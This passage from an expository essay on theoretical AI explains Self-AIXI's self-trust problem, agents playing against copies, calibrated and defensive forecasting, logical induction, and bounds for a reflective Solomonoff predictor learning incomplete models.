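Wyeth also shows that with the oracle, the joint mixture and the product of Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures dominate each other. The oracle lets a program split a joint hypothesis into one rule for actions and one for observations, or combine two such rules into a joint one. The two agents therefore start with different biases about how much they are part of the world, but each can learn what the other assumes.

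### Sink or swim

These convergence results concern what the agent actually does. Wyeth shows why this may not be enough with an example suggested by a contributor called Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping into the water it could choose to sink and drown.

Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step if it stays where it is and nothing in the step when it jumps in. If it then swims, it earns 1 in every later step, and if it sinks, it earns nothing more. Each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.9, and values are weighted averages of future rewards. Staying is then worth 0.5, and jumping in and swimming is worth 0.9.

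If the agent gives itself a probability p of swimming once it is in the water, jumping is worth 0.9p. It jumps only if p is above 5/9, or about 0.56. At p = 0.4, jumping is worth 0.36, so it stays.

The agent correctly predicts that it will stay. If it were in the water, it would swim, because it would then compare a value of 1 with a value of 0. But it cannot learn this on the island. While the agent stays there, a strategy that would swim in the water predicts the same actions as one that would sink, so their relative weights never change.

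Players with dogmatic priors get stuck in a similar way, but they expect harm from the world, whereas this agent expects it from its own future choices. AIXI would jump in at once because it plans the swim along with the jump. For the same reason, it would also keep sending the robot back into the radiation. Wyeth suspects an inherent trade-off, because an agent that always trusts itself to follow its plans cannot consider that something might interfere with them.

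Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent is "sensible off-policy". The shortfall is the difference between the best possible value and the value under ζ. Their condition limits the ratio of the expected shortfall after the worst available action to the expected shortfall after the action the agent takes. When each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.9, this ratio must be below 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

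Once ζ confidently predicts that the swimmer will stay, the shortfall is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on the island and 1 − p in the water. The condition then requires 1 − p to be below about 0.44, so p must be above about 0.56, the same threshold above which the agent jumps. In this example, the condition therefore assumes that the agent trusts itself enough to jump, which supports Wyeth's complaint that it essentially assumes the conclusion. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in some exotic classes of worlds, but according to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of strategies and worlds.

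In July 2025, Wyeth proposed a theorem with a more transparent assumption. He assumed that the world is deterministic and that the agent gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the true hypothesis, which combines the actual world with the agent's actual strategy. He claimed that if δ is small enough, the agent's expected reward is within ε of the best possible. Wyeth has since added a notice that the theorem is "currently broken", because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take. He thinks a special kind of reflective oracle might repair the proof, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

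The swimmer example shows where the argument fails. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 99.9 per cent to the true hypothesis, under which it stays where it is but would swim if it were in the water. This hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero, so when the agent works out what would follow a jump, it considers only the other 0.1 per cent, the hypotheses under which it might jump. If most of them predict that it jumps and then sinks, it expects to drown and doesn't jump. It would still refuse if their share were only a millionth, because the true hypothesis would still be excluded from the calculation. As in the cosmic ray example, the agent avoids an action because only a malfunctioning version of itself would take it.

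Occasional random actions can get the agent unstuck. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a version of Self-AIXI that takes a random action with a small probability τ and otherwise acts as before. The paper proves, without the assumption about off-policy behaviour, that this agent's performance eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible.

If τ is 2 per cent and there are two actions, the swimmer jumps by accident after about 100 steps on average. It then swims with probability 0.99. This works well here, but random actions are dangerous where a mistake at any step could be fatal. If an agent on a cliff path has a 0.01 probability of stepping off the edge at each step, it has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 steps.

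### Playing against a copy

An agent can also benefit from links between its actions and the rest of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025 by a team mostly at Google, studies agents that use such links. Each of these agents' hypotheses is a "universe" that describes the agent together with its surroundings and any other agents, so an agent can learn something about similar agents by observing its own choices.

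The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent. The payoffs are the same as earlier: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so an agent following causal decision theory defects.

Now suppose the agent gives probability q to the other player making the same choice as itself, whichever that is. Cooperation is then worth 3q, and defection is worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Cooperation is better if q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. An agent that is sure it faces an exact copy expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

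The agents can reach such beliefs without reading each other's code. They might, for example, be AI systems built from the same base model, or they might have independently arrived at the same solution to a problem. The paper also proves that a Solomonoff-style prior always implies some statistical connection between an agent's strategy and its environment, because universes with similar agents take fewer bits to describe.

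This connection can be weak at first. Suppose the agent's program is 1,000 bits long and 20 more bits are enough to specify a second copy. A copy then has a prior probability of about 2^(−20), or one in a million, compared with about 2^(−1000) for any particular unrelated program of the same length. But there are about 2^1000 such programs, so together they can be far more probable than the copy. The agent would then need evidence to reach the threshold of 5/7. If the other hypotheses gave each match a probability of 1/2, about 20 moves that matched the agent's own would bring the odds to about even, and two more would bring the probability of a copy to about 0.8.

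For such agents to learn to predict each other, their prior needs a grain of truth. The paper's prior covers all computable universes and uses reflective oracles to include universes that contain such agents. The paper also introduces a "reflective universal inductor" as an alternative to Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle.

If the prior contains a grain of truth, the agents' play converges to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, up to any small epsilon. In this equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are connected with those of others. Mutual cooperation between copies can therefore be an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

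Agents in a subjective equilibrium may still be wrong about the results of choices that nobody makes. Suppose two copies have always defected, and each thinks that if it cooperated, the other would still defect with probability 0.9. Cooperation is then worth 0.3 and defection at least 1, so both continue to defect and never find out that the other would have cooperated too. The swimmer makes the same mistake. The paper therefore also defines an embedded equilibrium, in which the agents take account of how similar they really are.

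Wyeth suggests choosing a "cooperative" reflective oracle for games between copies of an agent, but has not worked out what such an oracle would do. The choice of oracle could then determine part of the outcome before the agents have learned anything, as in the coordination games between players who share an oracle.

All of these agents also require unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant, who wanted a theory of agents smaller than their world, count this requirement among the main limitations of reflective oracles. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to address this limitation directly. An agent like AIXI would never have to decide whether to use a calculator, as a real agent sometimes does, because it would never need one.

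## Guarantees that do not need the true world among the hypotheses (1998 to 2026)

The repairs described so far enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the true world. Another approach is to accept weaker guarantees. Since the 1990s, statisticians and computer scientists have designed forecasters whose guarantees hold on every sequence, including one that an opponent chooses in response to the forecasts. These forecasters may never approach the true probabilities, but they are certain to be calibrated in some sense, or to learn rules that describe only part of the world.

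### Randomised forecasts

Oakes's argument shows that no rule that turns past weather into a definite forecast is calibrated on every sequence. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence if she chooses her forecasts partly at random. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature. In the usual form of this game, Nature sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw, and must choose the weather before that draw.

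This strategy shows why randomising helps. The forecaster announces only whole percentages and keeps a separate record for each. Suppose it rained on 6 more of the days when she announced 50 per cent than the forecasts implied, and on 3 fewer of the days when she announced 51 per cent. She now announces 50 per cent with probability 1/3 and 51 per cent with probability 2/3.

She tries to keep the sum of the squared errors in her records from growing quickly. If it rains, the error at 50 per cent may grow by 0.5 and the one at 51 per cent may shrink by 0.49. Multiplying each change by its probability and by the size of the existing error shows its effect on the squares. The harm is 1/3 × 6 × 0.5 = 1 and the benefit is 2/3 × 3 × 0.49 = 0.98. If it stays dry, the harm is 1.02 and the benefit is 1. In both cases the harm exceeds the benefit by only 0.02, so the records hardly get worse on average.

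If one of her records is exactly balanced, the forecaster announces that percentage. Otherwise she can always find two such neighbouring percentages. Rain can only come more often than forecast after forecasts of 0 per cent, and less often after forecasts of 100 per cent, so somewhere in between an excess of rain must change to a shortage.

Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that a randomised forecaster's calibration error cannot in general shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of days. Several known strategies achieve this rate, at which halving the error takes about four times as many days.

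The guarantee depends on keeping the draw secret. If a contrarian world contains a copy of the forecaster that makes its own random draws, the world can react only to the copy's forecast, and the strategy works. If the copy uses the same random bits as the forecaster, the forecast can be computed in advance within the world, and Oakes's argument applies again.

### Forecasts that the world may read in advance

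A weather forecaster who has to hide her forecasts until the weather is settled is not much use to the public. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, therefore looked for a guarantee that a forecaster can meet without randomising. Let p_t be the forecast for day t, and let y_t be 1 if it rains and 0 if not. A test is a function w that gives each possible forecast a weight between 0 and 1. A forecaster is weakly calibrated if, on every sequence,

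(1/T) × the sum of w(p_t)(y_t − p_t) over the first T days → 0

for every test whose graph has no jumps and limited slope. Ordinary calibration also allows tests that jump, for instance by counting a forecast of 0.4999 fully and one of 0.5001 not at all. A continuous test has to give these two forecasts nearly the same weight.

Kakade and Foster constructed a deterministic forecaster that is weakly calibrated. A reader can make its forecasts calibrated in the ordinary sense, up to a small error, by rounding them at random. For example, if the published forecast is 0.8606, the reader uses 0.87 with probability 0.06 and 0.86 otherwise. This works even if Nature knows the published forecast, as long as the rounding is private.

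In *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), Vovk, Takemura and Shafer obtained similar results by imagining a sceptic who bets against the forecaster. The forecast p is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Before hearing the forecast, the sceptic has to announce a continuous function S, where S(p) is the number of tickets he would buy at price p and a negative number means selling. His capital then changes by S(p)(y − p), where y is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise.

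If there is a price p at which S(p) = 0, the forecaster announces it and no bet takes place. Otherwise, since S is continuous, it is either positive at every price or negative at every price. If it is positive, the sceptic buys at any price, so the forecaster announces 1, the most a ticket can pay. If it is negative, he sells at any price, so she announces 0 and he receives nothing for the tickets. The sceptic therefore never makes a profit, whatever the weather.

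This construction turns any continuous betting strategy into a forecasting method, but the method is only as good as the strategy. Suppose the sceptic tests only whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster can then announce 1 whenever it has rained more often than her forecasts implied, and 0 whenever it has rained less often. The gap between the sum of her forecasts and the number of rainy days never exceeds 1, even though the forecasts are worthless. Weak calibration requires the sceptic to run many tests at once, each concentrating on forecasts near one value.

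Vovk and colleagues tried such a forecaster on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule. When the zeros began, its forecasts moved fairly quickly towards 0, whereas Laplace's rule still gives a 1 a probability of about 0.25 after a thousand zeros. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), a survey of these methods, describes them as correcting past mistakes instead of trying to foresee the future. The idea predates the name "defensive forecasting". *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits the continuous version essentially to Levin, who also made Solomonoff's theory precise.

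### What calibration leaves unlearned

Suppose a contrarian world outputs 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A defensive forecaster with narrow tests may start at 0.5, and the world outputs 0. That forecast was too high, so the forecaster announces 0 next, and the world outputs 1. Since 0 was too low, the next forecast must be between 0 and 0.5, and it is about 0.25. The world outputs 1 again, and the next two forecasts are about 0.375 and 0.44.

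Vovk and colleagues explain that the forecasts must tend to 1/2. They would still fail a test that jumps at 1/2, since every forecast below 1/2 is followed by a 1 and every other forecast by a 0. But they pass every continuous test, and an observer who reads them only to a limited number of decimals cannot detect the failure.

The calibrated forecaster therefore does no better than M, whose forecasts also tend to 1/2 in its own contrarian world, and it still does not learn the rule.

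A calibrated forecaster can miss even simple patterns. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates correctly between 100 and 0 per cent, and another always announces 50 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average squared error of 0 and the second has one of 0.25. If the sceptic may also take yesterday's weather into account, he can profit from the constant forecast by buying tickets only after dry days. The patterns a defensive forecaster learns therefore depend on which bets it has to withstand.

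### Players who read the same forecast

Calibrated forecasts are enough to bring players close to equilibrium, even if the forecaster does not learn the rule. In Kakade and Foster's scheme, a weakly calibrated algorithm publishes a forecast of all the players' moves before each round. Each player privately rounds the forecast at random and plays the best reply to the rounded forecast. The algorithm uses only past moves and does not require the players' preferences.

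Let π(f) be the probabilities of the players' moves after a forecast f. Because the forecasts are calibrated, any forecast f that the algorithm uses often must be close to π(f), so f is nearly a fixed point of π. At a fixed point, each player replies nearly optimally to the others, which is an approximate Nash equilibrium. Most published forecasts are therefore close to such an equilibrium, although they may move between equilibria forever.

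Here the players need neither a grain of truth in their beliefs nor an oracle to select an equilibrium, but they must all rely on the same forecasting algorithm and trust forecasts that are guaranteed only to be calibrated. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) stresses that the forecasts must be deterministic to remain calibrated when the players see them before choosing. With ordinary randomised calibration, the players' average behaviour approaches only a correlated equilibrium, a weaker notion in which their moves may depend on common signals.

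Convergence can be slow, since the constants in Kakade and Foster's result grow exponentially with the number of players and moves. Hazan and Kakade's *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* suggests that no algorithm avoids this kind of slowness. A fast algorithm with low calibration error would also give a fast way to calculate approximate Nash equilibria, and most computer scientists think it unlikely that such a method exists.

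### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues used a similar betting scheme for uncertainty about mathematics. A person who knows how to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π may still not know whether it is odd. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires every logical consequence of one's beliefs to be at least as probable as the beliefs themselves.

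In their framework, a reasoner gives every mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1 dollar, which stands for its probability. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true. Each day, a slow process outputs more proofs, and the reasoner sets new prices. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader's running time on day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.

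A trader exploits the market if his possible losses stay within a fixed limit while his possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit its prices. For instance, the price of "1 + 1 = 2" cannot stay at 50 cents, because a trader could buy a share every day and, once the proof appeared, make a guaranteed profit of 50 cents on each new share.

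Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this criterion. It simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into a single trader. Each day, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the combined trader's orders vary continuously with the prices.

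The algorithm learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but running it on the number n takes far longer than n days. For each n, the n-th statement says that the program's output on n is 0, 1 or 2. If the price of the n-th statement on day n kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy each time, wait for the proof, and earn at least 5 cents on each purchase. So from some day on, the inductor gives the n-th statement a high probability by day n, long before anyone has finished running the program on n.

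Logical inductors are also calibrated, though in a limited sense. Suppose every statement in an easily generated list can be proved or refuted, and the inductor gives infinitely many of them a probability near 80 per cent. If the share of those that are true settles down as the list goes on, it settles near 80 per cent. Otherwise, it still returns to near 80 per cent infinitely often.

An example from *Logical Induction* shows why we cannot ask for a stronger guarantee. Statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on. Each block depends on a different, extremely distant digit of π. If the digit is even, every statement in the block is true, and if it is odd, every statement is false. A reasoner who cannot calculate the digits should give every statement a probability of 50 per cent. But if the block of 10,000 is true, at least 90 per cent of the statements so far are true, and if the next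 block of 100,000 is false, that share falls to 10 per cent or less. The share may keep swinging forever, even though the probabilities were reasonable.

### A statement about its own price

The traders' orders have to be continuous because mathematical statements can refer to the market's own prices. One such statement, for each day n, is "on day n, the price of this statement is below 80 cents". At a price of 70 cents the statement is true and a buyer gains 30 cents, while at 90 cents it is false and a seller gains 90 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, no price would be stable. Because their orders vary continuously, they neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

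Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the n-th statement on day n tends to 80 cents, and that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be slightly above or below that value. If only half of the statements were true in the long run, a trader could sell at about 80 cents and make an average profit of 30 cents per statement, so the share of true statements has to keep returning to about 80 per cent.

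With a threshold of 50 cents, these statements are a mathematical version of the contrarian world, and their price tends to 50 cents, just as M's forecasts tend to 1/2. But the inductor's prices on any given day are computable, so anyone with enough computing time can calculate that day's price to many decimals and find out which statements are true. The guarantee covers only traders with less computing time than the inductor, which is how the inductor can be computable without contradicting Putnam.

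This protection comes without a useful bound on errors. M's total squared error in a computable world is at most about K(μ) ln 2 / 2. For a logical inductor, the theorems show only that the price eventually comes within any given distance of the right value and stays there, which may take extremely long. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their convergence bounds are poor, that the algorithm wastes resources, and that it cannot decide which questions are worth thinking about. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also prove that the limiting prices dominate M, so a logical inductor can do everything M can, but only in the limit of infinite time.

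### Models that describe part of the world

A rule that covers only some features of the world is an intermediate case between calibration and full knowledge of the probabilities. Kosoy (2017) argues in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that an environment may be far too complex for a forecaster to model but still have simple features that the forecaster should learn. One example is a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, whatever process chooses the other bits.

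An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions over sequences that contains every mixture of its members. An ordinary hypothesis is a set with one member. A larger set represents partial knowledge without assigning probabilities to its members. For example, suppose a sensor has three possible readings, and 30 per cent of the time it shows one of them at random. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is measuring. The model is the set of all distributions that meet these minimums.

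Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster that learns every model on the list that the world satisfies. For each such model, the distance between the forecasts and the set of distributions the model permits tends to 0 with probability 1. This holds even if an adversary chooses the world from within the model and makes it depend on the forecasts.

The proof again uses a market of gamblers. Suppose the forecast gives one of the sensor's readings a probability of 0.04. A gambler who trusts the model can buy a ticket on that reading for 0.04, although under the model it is worth at least 0.1. Whenever a forecast lies outside a model, some bet is fair according to the forecast and favourable under every distribution in the model. The proof needs the model to contain all mixtures of its distributions so that such a bet always exists. The forecaster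 chooses its forecasts so that the gamblers together cannot make a net profit, and each can therefore win only a limited amount. As a result, the forecasts cannot stay outside a model that the world satisfies.

In one example, a contrarian chooses the odd bits of a sequence to oppose this forecaster, and each even bit repeats the bit before it. If the list contains the model "even bits repeat", the forecaster comes to predict the even bits with near certainty, but it learns nothing useful about the odd ones.

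Kosoy's theorem is very general, but it gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy deliberately leaves computational complexity aside. The theorem is also about a specially built forecaster, so it does not show whether a Solomonoff predictor learns partial rules.

### Kusum's bound for the reflective predictor

In August 2026, Kusum answered this question for the reflective Solomonoff predictor, with an explicit bound. In this result, an incomplete model assigns each history an interval of allowed probabilities that the next bit is 1. Two computable functions, l and u, give the lower and upper ends of the interval. If a rule determines the next bit, l and u are both 0 or both 1, and if it places no constraint on the bit, l is 0 and u is 1.

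The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis ν that corrects it. If the predictor's forecast lies between l and u, ν makes the same forecast, and otherwise ν uses the nearest permitted value. For a rule about selected bits, ν follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor everywhere else.

1. **Dominance.** A program can calculate ν from l, u and approximations to the predictor's forecasts, so ν belongs to the reflective class. On every sequence, the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of ν by at most (K(l,u) + C) ln 2. Here K(l,u) is the length of the shortest program that calculates both bounds, and C is a constant that does not depend on them.

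2. **Steps without a violation.** Whenever the forecast is permitted, ν and the predictor have the same loss. The whole difference therefore comes from steps where the forecast was outside the interval.

3. **Steps with a violation.** Suppose the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and the predictor forecasts 0.3. Then ν forecasts 0.6. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected log loss is about 0.95 for the predictor and 0.63 for ν, a difference of 0.32. The difference is smallest when the truth is at the near end of the interval, 0.6, and even then it is about 0.19. By Pinsker's inequality, it is always at least twice the squared distance between the forecast and the interval, which is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 here.

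Write d_t for the distance between the forecast at step t and the permitted interval, which is 0 if the forecast lies inside. Adding up the steps gives

2 × the expected sum over all t of d_t² ≤ (K(l,u) + C) ln 2.

If K(l,u) + C is 100 bits, the limits are the same as for a 100-bit world under Solomonoff's theorem, except that errors are measured from the edge of the interval. The bound does not include K(μ), so the true source μ may be incomputable even with the oracle, as long as it stays within the bounds l and u.

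Kusum extends the result to statements about the next m bits, such as "with probability at least 0.9, at least one of the next seven bits is a 1". The bound is then about m times as large, because the proof has to treat m interleaved series of forecasts separately.

### Why the comparison must stay in the class

The proof depends on the predictor dominating a hypothesis that uses the predictor's own forecasts. M does not in general dominate the hypothesis built from its own forecasts, because those forecasts are only limit-computable. Using a hypothesis that instead assigns probability 1/2 to each value of the bits the rule leaves open does not repair the proof, because M's gains on those bits can offset repeated losses on the others.

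Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, had already shown that a learner can keep its total loss at most a constant above that of the best expert in a list, even if the experts "second-guess" it by basing their advice on its current prediction. The advice must vary continuously with that prediction. The reflective class always meets this condition, because a program that works from approximate forecasts cannot respond to them discontinuously.

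Kusum's bound directly implies that the reflective predictor learns every computable rule for selected bits. Its probability for the correct bit tends to 1 at the positions the rule covers, whatever determines the other bits. Lattimore and colleagues showed in 2011 that the ordinary M can fail at this. Only its normalised version succeeds.

The result also covers rules that involve chance. In a classification task, for example, each label might match a computable function of the image 90 per cent of the time, while the images can be chosen in any way. The reflective predictor's forecasts for the labels then converge to the right probabilities with probability 1. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether their theorem for normalised M extends to such rules. Kusum's argument does not settle this, so the question remains open for the ordinary predictor.

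### Calibration without a separate algorithm

The same method shows that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence. Suppose it forecasts a 0.3 chance of rain on many days, but rain falls on 40 per cent of them. Another hypothesis matches the predictor except on those days, when it forecasts 0.405. Its log loss on those days is lower by about 0.0225 nats on average. If dominance limits its total advantage to 100 bits, or about 69.3 nats, the error can last for at most about 3,100 such days.

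Kusum proves that the weighted average of the predictor's errors tends to 0 for any computable function that gives each forecast a weight between 0 and 1, provided the total weight grows without limit. Dividing by the total weight rules out lasting errors on forecasts that become ever rarer but keep recurring. Kakade and Foster's condition allows such errors because they divide by the number of all days. The reflective predictor sees each outcome before it makes the next forecast, but logical inductors may have to wait a long time to learn whether a statement is true, so their corresponding average may return to 0 only from time to time.

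This guarantee does not conflict with Oakes's result, because a computable function of a real number is continuous, so it cannot jump at 1/2. The guarantee therefore holds even in the contrarian world that no program with access to the oracle can generate, although the outcome with the higher predicted probability never occurs there.
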